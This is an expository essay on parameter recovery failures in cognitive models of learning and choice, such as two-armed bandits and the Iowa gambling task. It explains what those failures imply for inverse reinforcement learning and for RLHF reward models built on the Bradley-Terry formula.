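# Parameter recovery failures in cognitive modelling and what they imply for reward learning

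## How researchers infer hidden values from choices

Psychologists and psychiatrists use cognitive modelling to measure what they cannot observe directly, such as how quickly a person learns from reward. The researcher writes an equation for how people learn and choose, has a person play a simple game, and finds the numbers in the equation (its parameters) that best explain the person's choices. Researchers then treat these numbers as facts about the person. To test whether this is justified, they can simulate players with known parameters, fit the equation to the simulated choices, and check whether they get the same numbers back. This test is called parameter recovery, and models in regular use have failed it.

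Reward learning is a field of AI research that tries to use people's choices to infer what they want, so that engineers can train an AI system to provide it. Its central equation is almost the same as the one psychologists use.

### A game with two slot machines

The usual first example is the two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses a version in which the player makes 1,000 choices. One machine gives a point on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the player has to learn which is which.

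The standard model gives the player a running estimate, Q, of what each machine is worth. After a play that pays r (one point or nothing), the estimate for that machine changes according to the delta rule:

Q(new) = Q + α(r − Q)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the player got and what she expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference she adds to her estimate. If α is 0, her estimate never changes, and if α is 1, it becomes whatever the machine paid last time.

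A second rule turns estimates into choices. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its estimated value:

P(option k) = exp(βQ(k)) / sum of exp(βQ(i)) over all options i

Here β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the machine she values more. (Some papers report the temperature itself, so that high numbers mean noisy choices.)

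A player with α = 0.1 and β = 5 currently values the left machine at 0.2 and the right one at 0.5. The difference is 0.3, and multiplying it by β gives 1.5. With two options, the softmax rule reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), so the probability of playing right is about 0.82. If she plays right and the machine pays nothing, the prediction error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. A tenth of that is −0.05, so her estimate for the right machine drops to 0.45. Her estimate for the left machine stays at 0.2 because she did not play it. On the next trial, the probability of playing right is 0.78. If her learning rate had been 0.5, the estimate would have fallen to 0.25 and the probability to 0.56.

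### From the choices back to the parameters

The researcher sees none of these estimates, only the choices and the payouts. But each candidate pair of α and β implies a probability for every choice the player made, given what had happened up to then, and multiplying those probabilities together gives the likelihood of that pair. Suppose the player above goes right again after her disappointment. With α = 0.1 the probability of her two choices together is 0.82 × 0.78, or 0.64. With α = 0.5 it is 0.82 × 0.56, or 0.46. Two choices therefore speak for the slower learner by a factor of only 1.4, but over hundreds of trials such factors can mount up. (A computer may round the product of a thousand probabilities down to zero, so in practice researchers add logarithms.)

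Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the α and β that make the observed sequence of choices most probable. The search for that pair starts from a guess and may stop at a local maximum, so Wilson and Collins advise running it from many starting points.

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation adds a prior, which specifies in advance how plausible each parameter value is, and maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior. If earlier studies mostly found β between 1 and 10, a prior that favours that range can stop a very consistent player from getting an estimate of β = 400. Priors can make estimates more accurate, though badly chosen ones cause new problems.

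Hierarchical Bayesian estimation treats each player's α and β as draws from a group distribution, and estimates that distribution and every player's parameters together. A player whose choices carry little information therefore gets an estimate close to the group average. As researchers generally run it, the method gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, whereas maximum likelihood and MAP give a single best value.

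### What the fitted numbers are for

Clinical researchers often use learning models to compare patients with healthy volunteers. People with depression or anxiety tend to dwell on bad outcomes, and a learning model can explain this in two ways. They may find bad outcomes worse than other people do, or they may learn more from each one, which the model represents as a higher learning rate for punishments. The two explanations call for different treatments. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, pooled 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients, to find out which explanation was right.

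Pike and Robinson's answer depended on how they pooled the data. When they combined the reported parameters in the ordinary way, patients had lower inverse temperatures, and no learning rate differed reliably between the groups. They then used each participant's parameters to simulate how that person would have played five standard games, and refitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. In this second analysis, patients had the higher punishment learning rate, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference in inverse temperature almost disappeared. That is a small difference to base a therapy on, but Pike and Robinson suggest, with some caution, that therapists might encourage patients to pause before changing their behaviour after something bad happens, and that learning rates could serve as an early sign in drug trials of whether a treatment is working. Both suggestions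 assume that the fitted learning rate measures how quickly a person learns.

Other studies correlate parameters with symptom severity. *Maladaptive striatal plasticity and abnormal reward‐learning in cervical dystonia* tested whether signalling by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is abnormal in patients with this movement disorder of the neck, and presented their lower fitted learning rate as evidence that it is. The rate was lowest in patients with the worst head and neck symptoms, but it had no clear relation to the total symptom score. Such correlations are often fragile. In *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, a study of young people with depression symptoms, the correlations between temperature and symptom scores were all weaker than 0.17, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Learning rates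 were not significantly related to depression or to anhedonia (a reduced capacity for pleasure).

Neuroscientists also use a player's fitted parameters to compute the prediction error she should have experienced on each trial, according to the model. They then look for brain activity in the scanner recordings that rises and falls with these computed errors. Prediction errors interest them because short bursts of firing in dopamine neurons seem to encode something similar.

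### Inferring what people want

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and an algorithm learns how to behave to score well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) mention that biologists use IRL to understand animals, and engineers use it for tasks they can demonstrate but cannot write a reward function for. They point out that when the aim is to copy a skill, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's. The match is essential when the aim is to learn what a person wants.

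Behaviour yields a reward function only with the help of a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's rewards to the choices they make. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) writes as follows:

P(action a in situation s) is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a))

This is the softmax rule again, but with Q* in place of Q. Q* is the correct long-run value of an action, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, whereas the bandit player's Q is her estimate so far.

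How much an observer can infer from a choice depends on β, which represents how reliably the person is assumed to choose what she prefers. Suppose a woman on her way to the station takes the path through the park although the street is quicker. One hypothesis is that the park is worth one unit more to her than the street, all things considered, and the other is that it is worth one unit less. If β is 5, her single choice favours the first hypothesis by a factor of exp(5), about 148 to 1. If β is 0.1, the factor is 1.1, and the observer learns almost nothing.

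*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Boltzmann rule from the assumption that a person settles for good enough, so that her average reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit this assumption. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions. The rule is therefore a sensible default for an observer who knows nothing else about the chooser, but the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

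Developers of large language models more often learn rewards from comparisons than from demonstrations, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lays it out, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives any answer a score r, on a large collection of such picks. The link between scores and picks is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

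P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Raters should choose equally between two answers with the same score, and should choose an answer that scores one point higher than the other 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is again maximum-likelihood estimation. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, using the reward model's score as the reward.

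The Bradley-Terry formula is still the default for pairwise preference data, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), and *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) treats it as equally central to training image generators. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of its commercial use in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes how Meta trained its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a network built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 turned the rankings into scores, which became the main reward in training. Seven of the eight models that Meta trained this way and released to the public raised engagement in week-long trials. The reward model learned what trained annotators find engaging, which is narrower than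 what users want from a conversation.

Comparisons are no longer the only source of reward, however. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others besides human feedback: answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model applies to open-ended answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model series, describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The language model instead grades answers using rubrics, which requires only a small set of human annotations. A faulty choice model therefore most directly affects systems that still learn from people's comparisons or demonstrations.

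### One equation, different unknowns

With two options and β set to 1, the softmax rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. Cognitive modelling and reward learning share this formula because both drew on the same mathematical psychology. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces Boltzmann rationality to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. The two fields differ in which quantities in the equation they assume are known.

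| | Modelling a bandit player | IRL | Training a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers observe | Choices and payouts | Actions in an environment | Which of two outputs a rater picked |
| They take as given | The payouts and the form of both rules | The choice model, often including β | The choice model, including β |
| They estimate | α and β for each person | The reward function | The reward function, as a network's scores |

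In a bandit study, the psychologist usually knows the rewards, having programmed the slot machines, and estimates how each participant chooses. Reward learning instead assumes a model of how people choose and uses it to estimate the rewards. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that RLHF typically treats β as one constant for every annotator and comparison, which assumes that all annotators are equally reliable all of the time. Differences in that reliability are much of what a psychologist running a bandit study would want to measure.

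The division is only approximate. A psychologist knows that a machine gave one point but not how much the player cares about a point, and Pike and Robinson warn that the fitted inverse temperature mixes sensitivity to outcomes with noise and exploration. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual IRL assumption that the person already knows how to get what she wants. Its example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films she likes. In the simplest version of the set-up, she chooses by the Boltzmann rule from her current estimates of the rewards, which improve over time. She is much like the bandit player, except that the observer has to infer the rewards.

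Psychology's experience with this equation matters to reward learning because reward learning often runs the same rule backwards, inferring rewards from choices. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when researchers know the reward, researchers cannot expect to use it to infer the correct reward when they don't. In bandit experiments, researchers do know the reward, or at least the payouts. The conditions for inference are also about as favourable as they get, because the game is built for the purpose and researchers often estimate only two or three numbers per person. Even so, those estimates have often proved unreliable.

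Reward models may still be reliable even if psychologists' parameter estimates are not. A psychologist needs an accurate value of α for a particular patient, but a reward model can be useful if it merely scores better answers above worse ones, so an error that makes the estimate of α useless may leave the ranking of answers unharmed. The question is which of the problems psychologists have found in estimating the chooser's parameters also affect estimates of rewards, and what reward-learning researchers should do about them.

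## What a parameter-recovery test shows

Nobody knows a real player's true learning rate, so researchers check their estimates on simulated players, whose parameters they have chosen themselves.

### The procedure

The researcher first decides how many machines the experiment has, how often each one pays, and how many choices the player makes. She then draws true values of α and β, usually at random from some range, and simulates a player with those values. The simulated player chooses by the softmax rule and learns by the delta rule. Next, the researcher fits the same model to the simulated choices, using the method she plans to use on real people. She repeats this for many simulated players and compares the estimates with the true values.

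Wilson and Collins ran the test on their two-armed bandit with 1,000 choices. They simulated 1,000 players, drawing α evenly from 0 to 1 and β from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, and fitted each player by maximum likelihood. The estimates were fairly close to the true values overall, but estimates of both α and β were less accurate when β was below 1 or above 10. Nearly half of the values in this exponential distribution fall outside that range.

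Parameters are hard to recover when β is very low or very high. When β is near 0, a player's choices depend little on what she has learned. Players with a β of 20 and a β of 40 both nearly always pick the machine they value more, so the researcher cannot tell them apart.

Whether this matters depends on where real people's parameter values fall. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the range of values from the researcher's own fits, or from published fits if she has no data yet, and as wide a range as possible if the model is new. This advice is sensible but a little circular, since a range taken from earlier fits is only as good as those fits. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, fitted the same simple model to 166 people's choices in a similar game. The estimated learning rates clustered near 0 and 1, with few in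 between, but it would be rash to assume that people's true learning rates follow that pattern.

Recovery can fail for three reasons. Different parameter values may predict exactly the same choices, they may predict nearly the same choices, or the fitting method may miss the best values even though the data are sufficient to identify them.

### Parameters that no data can separate

Spektor and Kellen illustrate complete failure with a model of short-term memory that Richard Schweickert published in 1993. A person who has studied a list of words can recall a word in two ways. With probability I, her memory of it is intact. If it is not intact, she can still reconstruct the word from what remains, with probability R. So

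P(recall) = I + (1 − I)R

Suppose she recalls 90% of the words. Her memories may be intact 90% of the time and she never reconstructs anything (I = 0.9, R = 0), or she may have no intact memories and reconstruct 90% of the words (I = 0, R = 0.9). I = 0.5 and R = 0.8 also give 90%, as do infinitely many other pairs. The experiment records only whether she recalled each word, so testing her on a million more words would not show which pair is correct. The model is therefore non-identifiable, and researchers who use it have had to devise more complex experiments that constrain the two parameters.

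The standard learning model avoids the same problem only by making an assumption. van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, add a parameter γ for how much a player cares about a point, so that the learning rule becomes

V(new) = V + α(γr − V)

where V is the player's estimate, which was Q before. A player who values each point twice as much ends up with estimates exactly twice as large. If her β is also half as large, every choice probability stays the same on every trial. The choices therefore fix only the product of β and γ. (The paper describes it as a ratio, but its equations give the product.) The learning rate is unaffected.

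Researchers usually deal with this by setting γ to 1 for everybody, which assumes that all players care equally about a point. A recovery test will not expose this assumption if the researcher sets γ to 1 in both the simulation and the fit. The test can then recover β accurately for every simulated player, even though a real person's β still mixes consistency with sensitivity to outcomes, as Pike and Robinson warn.

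These are failures of global identifiability, which Spektor and Kellen define as a property of a model and a design, regardless of the data. A globally identifiable model can still fail on a particular data set, which they call a failure of local identifiability. Extreme performance is a common cause. Suppose a player picks the machine with the higher estimate on every trial. Raising β always makes her choices more probable, so the likelihood has no peak, and the estimate of β climbs until the program stops the search.

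A parameter can also lose its influence when another parameter takes a particular value. If β is 0, for instance, every value of α predicts the same choices. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes a model in which a weight sets the balance between reward learning and a second influence on choice. When the weight on reward learning is zero, the learning rate has no effect, so the paper does not score its recovery there. At low weights the learning rate has some effect, but recovery can still be poor, even when the fitted model belongs to the right family.

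### Parameters that few data can separate

Sloppiness is a more common problem in learning models. Different parameter values predict different choices, but a change in one parameter can nearly offset a change in another, so telling those values apart takes a great deal of data. The learning rate and the inverse temperature trade off in this way.

A slow learner has α = 0.2 and β = 10, and a fast learner has α = 0.5 and β = 4. Both start with estimates of 0 for two machines, play the left one, and win a point. The slow learner's estimate for the left machine rises to 0.2, and multiplying it by her β gives 2. The fast learner's estimate rises to 0.5, and multiplying it by her β also gives 2. Both therefore play left again with probability 0.88.

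The next outcome on the left machine separates them. If it pays again, the estimates become 0.36 and 0.75, and multiplying each by its β gives 3.6 and 3. If it pays nothing, the estimates become 0.16 and 0.25, and the products are 1.6 and 1.

| Outcomes on the left machine | Slow learner plays left | Fast learner plays left | Choices needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.88 | 0.88 | No number is enough |
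| Win, win | 0.973 | 0.953 | About 500 |
| Win, no win | 0.83 | 0.73 | About 100 |

The last column assumes that the researcher restarts the game with new machines each time and records one choice after each such pair of outcomes. Suppose the slow learner is playing and has just won twice. She goes left 97.3% of the time, and each time she does, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio moves by 0.022 in favour of the slow learner. When she goes right, it moves by 0.58 in favour of the fast learner. On average, each choice adds a little under 0.006 in favour of the slow learner. The researcher needs about 530 choices to reach an expected total of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. If the fast learner is playing, the researcher needs about 440. After a win followed by a disappointment, each choice adds about 0.03 on average, so roughly 100 choices are enough.

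The reason becomes clear if one writes out what the player has learned about a machine. With a starting estimate of 0,

βQ = αβ × [latest outcome + (1 − α) × the outcome before it + (1 − α)² × the one before that + …]

The product αβ determines how strongly the latest outcome affects the next choice. α on its own determines only how fast the influence of older outcomes fades. To estimate α separately, a researcher needs to measure that fading, which shows most clearly when older outcomes disagree with newer ones. They rarely disagree when a machine keeps paying.

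*ATLAS* (2026) reports a similar result from a program that searched for the payout sequence that would best distinguish a learner with α = 0.2 from one with α = 0.05. In ten batches of 100 searches from different starting points, the best design always had the same form. At first only one machine pays, then both do, then only the other, then both again, and finally only the first. The program maximised expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an experiment reduces uncertainty about the parameters. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses this quantity to measure recoverability, which it defines as a property of the experiment.

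Spektor and Kellen measured how much ordinary design changes would improve parameter recovery. They simulated players with every combination of 100 learning rates between 0 and 1 and 100 inverse temperatures between 0 and 50, then estimated these parameters using Bayesian methods. Their basic experiment had 100 trials, split into four blocks, each with a different pair of machines. In the table, r² is the share of variance that the true and estimated values have in common, and width is the average width of the 95% interval as a share of the parameter's allowed range.

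| Design | α: r² | α: width | β: r² | β: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines, 100 trials | 0.83 | 42% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Two machines, 200 trials | 0.91 | 30% | 0.62 | 58% |
| Four machines, 100 trials | 0.88 | 34% | 0.61 | 60% |
| Unchosen machine's payout also shown, 100 trials | 0.90 | 30% | 0.64 | 58% |

Showing players what the other machine would have paid improved parameter recovery about as much as doubling the number of trials. This result assumes that people learn equally fast from payouts they received and payouts they missed, which Spektor and Kellen caution may not be true. The figures for β look very poor partly because the allowed range goes up to 50, and most values in that range produce almost identical play. Even with 2,000 trials, the average interval for β covered a third of the allowed range.

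Sloppiness also appears in real data. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* fitted models to ten data sets using a standard search algorithm and a neural network. The two methods produced substantially different parameters that explained the choices almost equally well. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the parameters are right.

### When the fitting method is at fault

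Sometimes the data are sufficient to identify the parameters, but the fitting method fails to find them. The search can get stuck at a local maximum even in a small model, and Wilson and Collins give a two-parameter example from learning and working memory. They also warn that poor recovery may be caused by a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely.

Recovery also depends on the choice of estimator. Maximum likelihood estimates converge on the true values as data accumulate, provided the model is identifiable. But Huys (2012), in *Behavioural data modelling*, uses an example with 200 trials to point out that their variance is high. Spektor and Kellen got better recovery from the simple model when they replaced maximum likelihood with the average of the Bayesian posterior distribution, the range of parameter values that remain plausible after seeing the data. When the likelihood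 has several peaks, the average takes all of them into account, while maximum likelihood uses only one.

A researcher who sees poor recovery can often work out the cause, because she knows the true parameter values. If they give the simulated choices a higher likelihood than the maximum-likelihood estimates do, the search has failed. If the search is working, she can simulate a much longer experiment to see whether the errors shrink. Errors that shrink with more trials point to sloppiness, while errors that persist suggest that the model is non-identifiable.

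Wilson and Collins also recommend correlating the estimates with each other to check for trade-offs. If the researcher drew α and β independently but players with high estimates of α tend to have low estimates of β, the fitting has created the relationship. Without this check, she might find the same pattern in real people and report that fast learners choose less consistently.

### How to measure recovery, and how the measures mislead

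Researchers have no common cut-off for good parameter recovery because the accuracy they need depends on the model and the field, according to *Parameter and Model Recovery of Reinforcement Learning Models for Restless Bandit Problems* (Danwitz, Mathar and colleagues, 2022). In that study's game, which had four machines whose payouts drifted, the correlation between true and estimated values rose from about 0.8 with 100 trials to about 0.93 with 300.

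Even at a recovery correlation of 0.8, noise in the fitted parameters substantially increases the number of participants a study needs. *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability* considers a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the learning rate and another variable, such as a symptom score. Because the fitted learning rates are noisy, she needs 60% more participants than a standard calculation would suggest. Working backwards from that figure gives a recovery correlation of about 0.8.

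The correlation, and its square r², also depend heavily on which true values the researcher simulates. Suppose estimates of α typically miss the true value by 0.1, whatever that value is. If the simulated players have learning rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation will be 0.94. If their learning rates are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, it will be 0.5, although the estimates are just as accurate. A researcher who simulates the full range and then recruits people whose learning rates nearly all fall between 0.2 and 0.4 will think her measurements are much better than they are.

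This explains how Spektor and Kellen's basic experiment could have an r² of 0.83 for the learning rate while the average interval covered 42% of the range. An interval that wide implies a typical error of about 0.1, which is small compared with the range from 0 to 1 but large compared with the differences researchers usually care about. A player with an estimate of 0.4 might easily have a true learning rate of 0.25 or 0.55.

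Correlations also don't detect constant errors. If every estimate of α came out 0.2 too high, the correlation with the true values would be perfect. The bias, the average of the estimates minus the true values, would reveal the error. Such a bias doesn't affect a comparison between patients and volunteers if it is the same in both groups, but it matters for computing the prediction errors a player experienced.

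Average bias can also be misleading, because overestimates at one end of the range may cancel underestimates at the other. Wilson and Collins therefore advise plotting the estimates against the true values. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), learning rates between 0.1 and 0.3 were recovered well as long as the simulated choices were not too noisy. Above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true learning rate and depended mainly on the amount of noise. A single correlation for the whole range would have been middling and obscured this difference.

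Methods that give a range of plausible values allow another measure, interval coverage, which is how often the 95% interval contains the true value. It should do so about 95% of the time. But a program that always returned the entire permitted range would score 100%, so coverage means little without the width. *SEAM* (2023), which models eye movements in reading, reports intervals that almost always contained the true value but were relatively wide, especially for the parameters that the model had added to earlier work. The paper sensibly advises caution in interpreting single best estimates. (Spektor and Kellen use the term "coverage ratio" for the width of the interval divided by the permitted range, which is a different thing from coverage.)

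Low coverage is a sign that the intervals overstate the precision of the estimates. When Spektor and Kellen tested a model of choices between gambles, the 95% intervals in one version of the experiment contained the true values only 57% to 66% of the time, depending on the parameter, even though the prior was the distribution from which they had drawn the true values. They conclude that Bayesian methods do not automatically solve the problems of sloppiness. But as they note, sloppiness should make intervals wider without making them miss the true values. With the right prior and the right model, a correct Bayesian calculation gives 95% coverage on average however sloppy the model is, so the shortfall more likely comes from a fault in the computation.

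### What follows from a pass or a failure

Wilson and Collins describe even successful recovery as a best-case scenario, because the researcher fits the data with the same model that generated them. Researchers cannot do this with data from real people, since the mind is surely more complicated than a delta rule and a softmax rule.

Small differences between the model and the player can spoil recovery. Spektor and Kellen simulated players who began with an estimate of 0.5 for each machine and fitted a model that assumed they began at 0, then did the reverse. Recovery dropped dramatically in both cases. This matters for real data because nobody knows what a player expects from a slot machine before trying it.

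A pass therefore supports the claim that if people learn and choose as the model describes, with parameters in the simulated range, this experiment and fitting method will recover those parameters about as accurately as in the simulation. It provides no evidence that people do learn and choose that way, because a model of a process that no one uses could pass perfectly.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If the estimates are unreliable when the model is exactly right, a researcher has no good reason to rely on them with real data, where the model is at best approximately right. She should not tell a patient that his learning rate is unusually high, or sort patients into treatments by it. But this conclusion applies only to the design, fitting method and range of values she tested. Poor recovery at β = 40 is harmless if everyone in the study has a β below 5, and a longer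 or better-designed experiment may pass.

A failure also does not show that the model is false, since the simulated players followed it exactly. The model may still be useful for some purposes. Random errors partly cancel across people, so a large study might still detect a difference between patients and volunteers, provided that the errors do not shift the two groups' estimates in different directions. A combination of parameters, such as the product αβ, may be recovered accurately even when neither parameter is.

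The model may also still predict well. Spektor and Kellen distinguish between recovering the true process behind the data and deciding which hypothesis the data best support. They note that a wrong model can still predict behaviour usefully. A researcher who mistook the slow learner for the fast one would badly misjudge how quickly that person learns. But after the learner had won twice in a row, the researcher's prediction of the next choice would be off by only two percentage points.

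## How well models of human and patient choices recover

### A card game for patients

Unreliable estimates do the most harm when researchers use them to describe patients, and the Iowa gambling task is one of the most popular tests for that purpose. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013) describes the rules. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also bring a loss. Over ten cards, the losses add up to $1,250 on A or B and $250 on C or D, so A and B lose money in the long run while C and D make it. Half of the cards in A and C bring a loss, compared with one in ten in B and D, where the losses are large.

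A patient may do badly on a card task because she cares too little about losses, forgets them, or chooses almost at random. The Expectancy Valence model, which Jerome Busemeyer and Julie Stout published in 2002, has a parameter for each possibility: the weight of losses against wins, memory for past payoffs, and consistency of choice.

*Bayesian parameter estimation in the Expectancy Valence model* (Wetzels, Vandekerckhove and colleagues, 2010) showed that this model is difficult to apply to a single participant. This may be because one participant provides little evidence about losses. In figures from Steingroever and colleagues, healthy people who clearly preferred the good decks took, on average, 10 cards from A, 14 from B, 36 from C and 40 from D. At the standard rates, such a player turns over only about ten cards on which the loss is bigger than the win, and the model has to estimate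 from these both how heavily she weighs losses and how quickly she forgets them.

Humphries, Bruno and colleagues (2014), in *The expectancy valence model of the Iowa Gambling Task*, fitted the model to people from several drug-using groups and to others who had played the game more than once. They found that one person's estimates could have two separate peaks. Spektor and Kellen retell the case of a participant with two best-fitting sets of parameters that fitted equally well. One set described someone with a good memory who chose impulsively but consistently, while the other described someone with a poor memory who chose inconsistently and paid more attention to losses than to wins. An average of the two might be the safest guess, but it would not help a clinician decide which description is right. Humphries and colleagues concluded that such estimates have little psychological significance.

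They got clearer results by holding the consistency parameter constant, which left two parameters to estimate. This assumes that everyone chooses equally consistently. If people differ in consistency, the difference has to show up in their estimates of memory or loss weight.

Wetzels and colleagues proposed hierarchical estimation instead, and a simulation study supports their proposal. In *A Model-Based fMRI Analysis With Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation*, Ahn, Krawitz and colleagues (2011) simulated 30 players who each took 100 cards according to the Prospect Valence Learning model, a closely related successor with four parameters. When they fitted each player separately by maximum likelihood, some estimates were at the limits of the allowed range, a sign that one player's choices contained too little information. Hierarchical estimates were much closer to the true values, though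 some error remained. Although the hierarchical method pulls estimates towards the group average, it still captured real differences between players in the memory parameter.

The true values in this comparison came from a hierarchical fit to real people, so they already lay close together, which might favour the hierarchical method. But Ahn and colleagues reached the same conclusion with randomly generated values, and Spektor and Kellen, who are sceptical about much else, cite the study as an example of satisfactory identifiability. A hundred cards may thus be enough to estimate a player's parameters if the researcher can assume that the player resembles the rest of the group, an assumption that is least safe for an unusual patient.

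### Four learning models and a dispute about priors

Spektor and Kellen found similar problems in games with slot machines. They tested four models of a 100-trial game that 166 people had played. The first is the standard model, with a single learning rate. The second has separate learning rates for outcomes that are better and worse than expected. The third has a single learning rate and perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their outcomes. The fourth has both separate learning rates and perseveration. For each model, they simulated 1,000 players with parameters drawn evenly from the allowed range, and another 1,000 with parameters distributed like the real people's estimates. They fitted every simulated player by both maximum likelihood and MAP.

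Across all these conditions, r² ranged from 0.05 to 0.48 (correlations of 0.22 to 0.69), depending on the model and the parameter. Recovery was best in the simplest model and worst in the model with two learning rates and no perseveration. Adding perseveration reduced recovery less than splitting the learning rate did. The estimates also misrepresented the group as a whole. Their spread matched the true spread in one of eight comparisons for the simplest model and in none for the two models with separate learning rates. Spektor and Kellen therefore doubt that researchers can safely use such estimates to compare groups.

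These figures probably understate how well the parameters recover for real people. The inverse temperature again went up to 50, far into the range where players with different values behave almost identically, and perseveration ran from −5 to 5 in a game where a win is worth 1. A player with a perseveration of 3 will usually stay with the same machine whatever it pays, so her choices contain little information about her learning rate. The players modelled on real people are not much more realistic, because the real people's estimates had clustered at the edges of the range.

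The psychologist Samuel Gershman had already proposed a remedy for these four models in 2016. His method fits an earlier data set by maximum likelihood, turns the distribution of those estimates into a prior, and uses that prior to fit new people's data by MAP estimation. He reported that these empirical priors made estimates more reliable, captured differences between people better and improved predictions.

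Spektor and Kellen objected that Gershman's priors treat the parameters as independent, whereas sloppiness concerns how parameters vary together. A prior that makes both low and high values plausible for the learning rate and the inverse temperature does little to separate a slow, consistent learner from a fast, noisier one. The priors also come from the same kind of unreliable estimates they are supposed to improve.

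In the simulations, neither method was consistently better. For the simplest model, r² could differ by as much as 0.10 depending on whether the prior matched the simulated population. For the model with all the additions, maximum likelihood was better in every case except the learning rates of players whose parameters were drawn from the prior. This doesn't refute Gershman's results, because a prior that pulls extreme estimates towards common values can prevent overfitting, and so improve predictions, without bringing each person's estimates closer to the truth. Spektor and Kellen suspect that this is how Gershman's prior worked.

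They then gave the idea a more favourable test, using a fully Bayesian version whose prior also records how the parameters vary together. They tested it on 64 gambles that people could accept or refuse, each with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The model has parameters for loss aversion (how much more a loss counts than an equal gain), how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and choice sensitivity, which is equivalent to the inverse temperature. Averaged over all the simulations, r² was 0.30 for loss aversion, 0.11 for the declining appeal of extra money and 0.02 for choice sensitivity.

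Spektor and Kellen conclude that informative priors have no systematic advantage over flat ones, but some of their figures do show an advantage. In one version of the experiment, when the players came from the same population as the prior, r² for loss aversion was 0.74, compared with 0.52 under a flat prior. For the value of money it was 0.42, compared with 0.29. The other version also shows gains in these two parameters. However, the matching prior made the stated precision less reliable. It produced the low interval coverage mentioned earlier, 57% to 66%, compared with 78% to 85% under the flat prior. Choice sensitivity was close to unrecoverable under both priors.

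Experiments with more trials, more machines or full feedback improved recovery more reliably. Spektor and Kellen advise putting effort into the design, since statistical methods alone cannot make up for uninformative data.

### Learning games with better results

Danwitz and colleagues report much better recovery in their game with drifting payouts, although the game looks harder. With 100 trials, the correlations for the model's three parameters were between 0.82 and 0.87. The lowest of these corresponds to an r² of 0.67, well above Spektor and Kellen's best average. With 500 trials, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.96. In a larger simulation with 300 trials, the correlations were still 0.89 or more for the noisiest quarter of players, those with the lowest inverse temperatures.

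The choice of simulated players is part of the explanation. Danwitz and colleagues drew the players' true parameter values from distributions they had fitted to real people's estimates in an earlier study, so very few players chose at random or always took the best machine. The drifting payouts may also help, because older outcomes keep differing from newer ones.

The most important difference is that the model has no learning rate to estimate. Its players learn by a Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain the player is about each machine as well as what she thinks it is worth. Her learning rate on each trial follows from that uncertainty:

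learning rate = uncertainty / (uncertainty + noise in the payouts)

With the values for noise and drift that Danwitz and colleagues used, the learning rate settles at about 0.5 for a machine a player keeps playing and climbs towards 0.94 for one she has ignored for a long time. These figures are the same for every player because the researchers fixed the noise and the speed of the drift at their true values. They estimated only the inverse temperature, a bonus for exploring uncertain machines, and perseveration. When they tried to estimate the properties of the game as well, fits to several players at once did not converge, and they think recovery would probably suffer. Their success with the three parameters therefore doesn't show that anyone can recover a learning rate from 100 trials.

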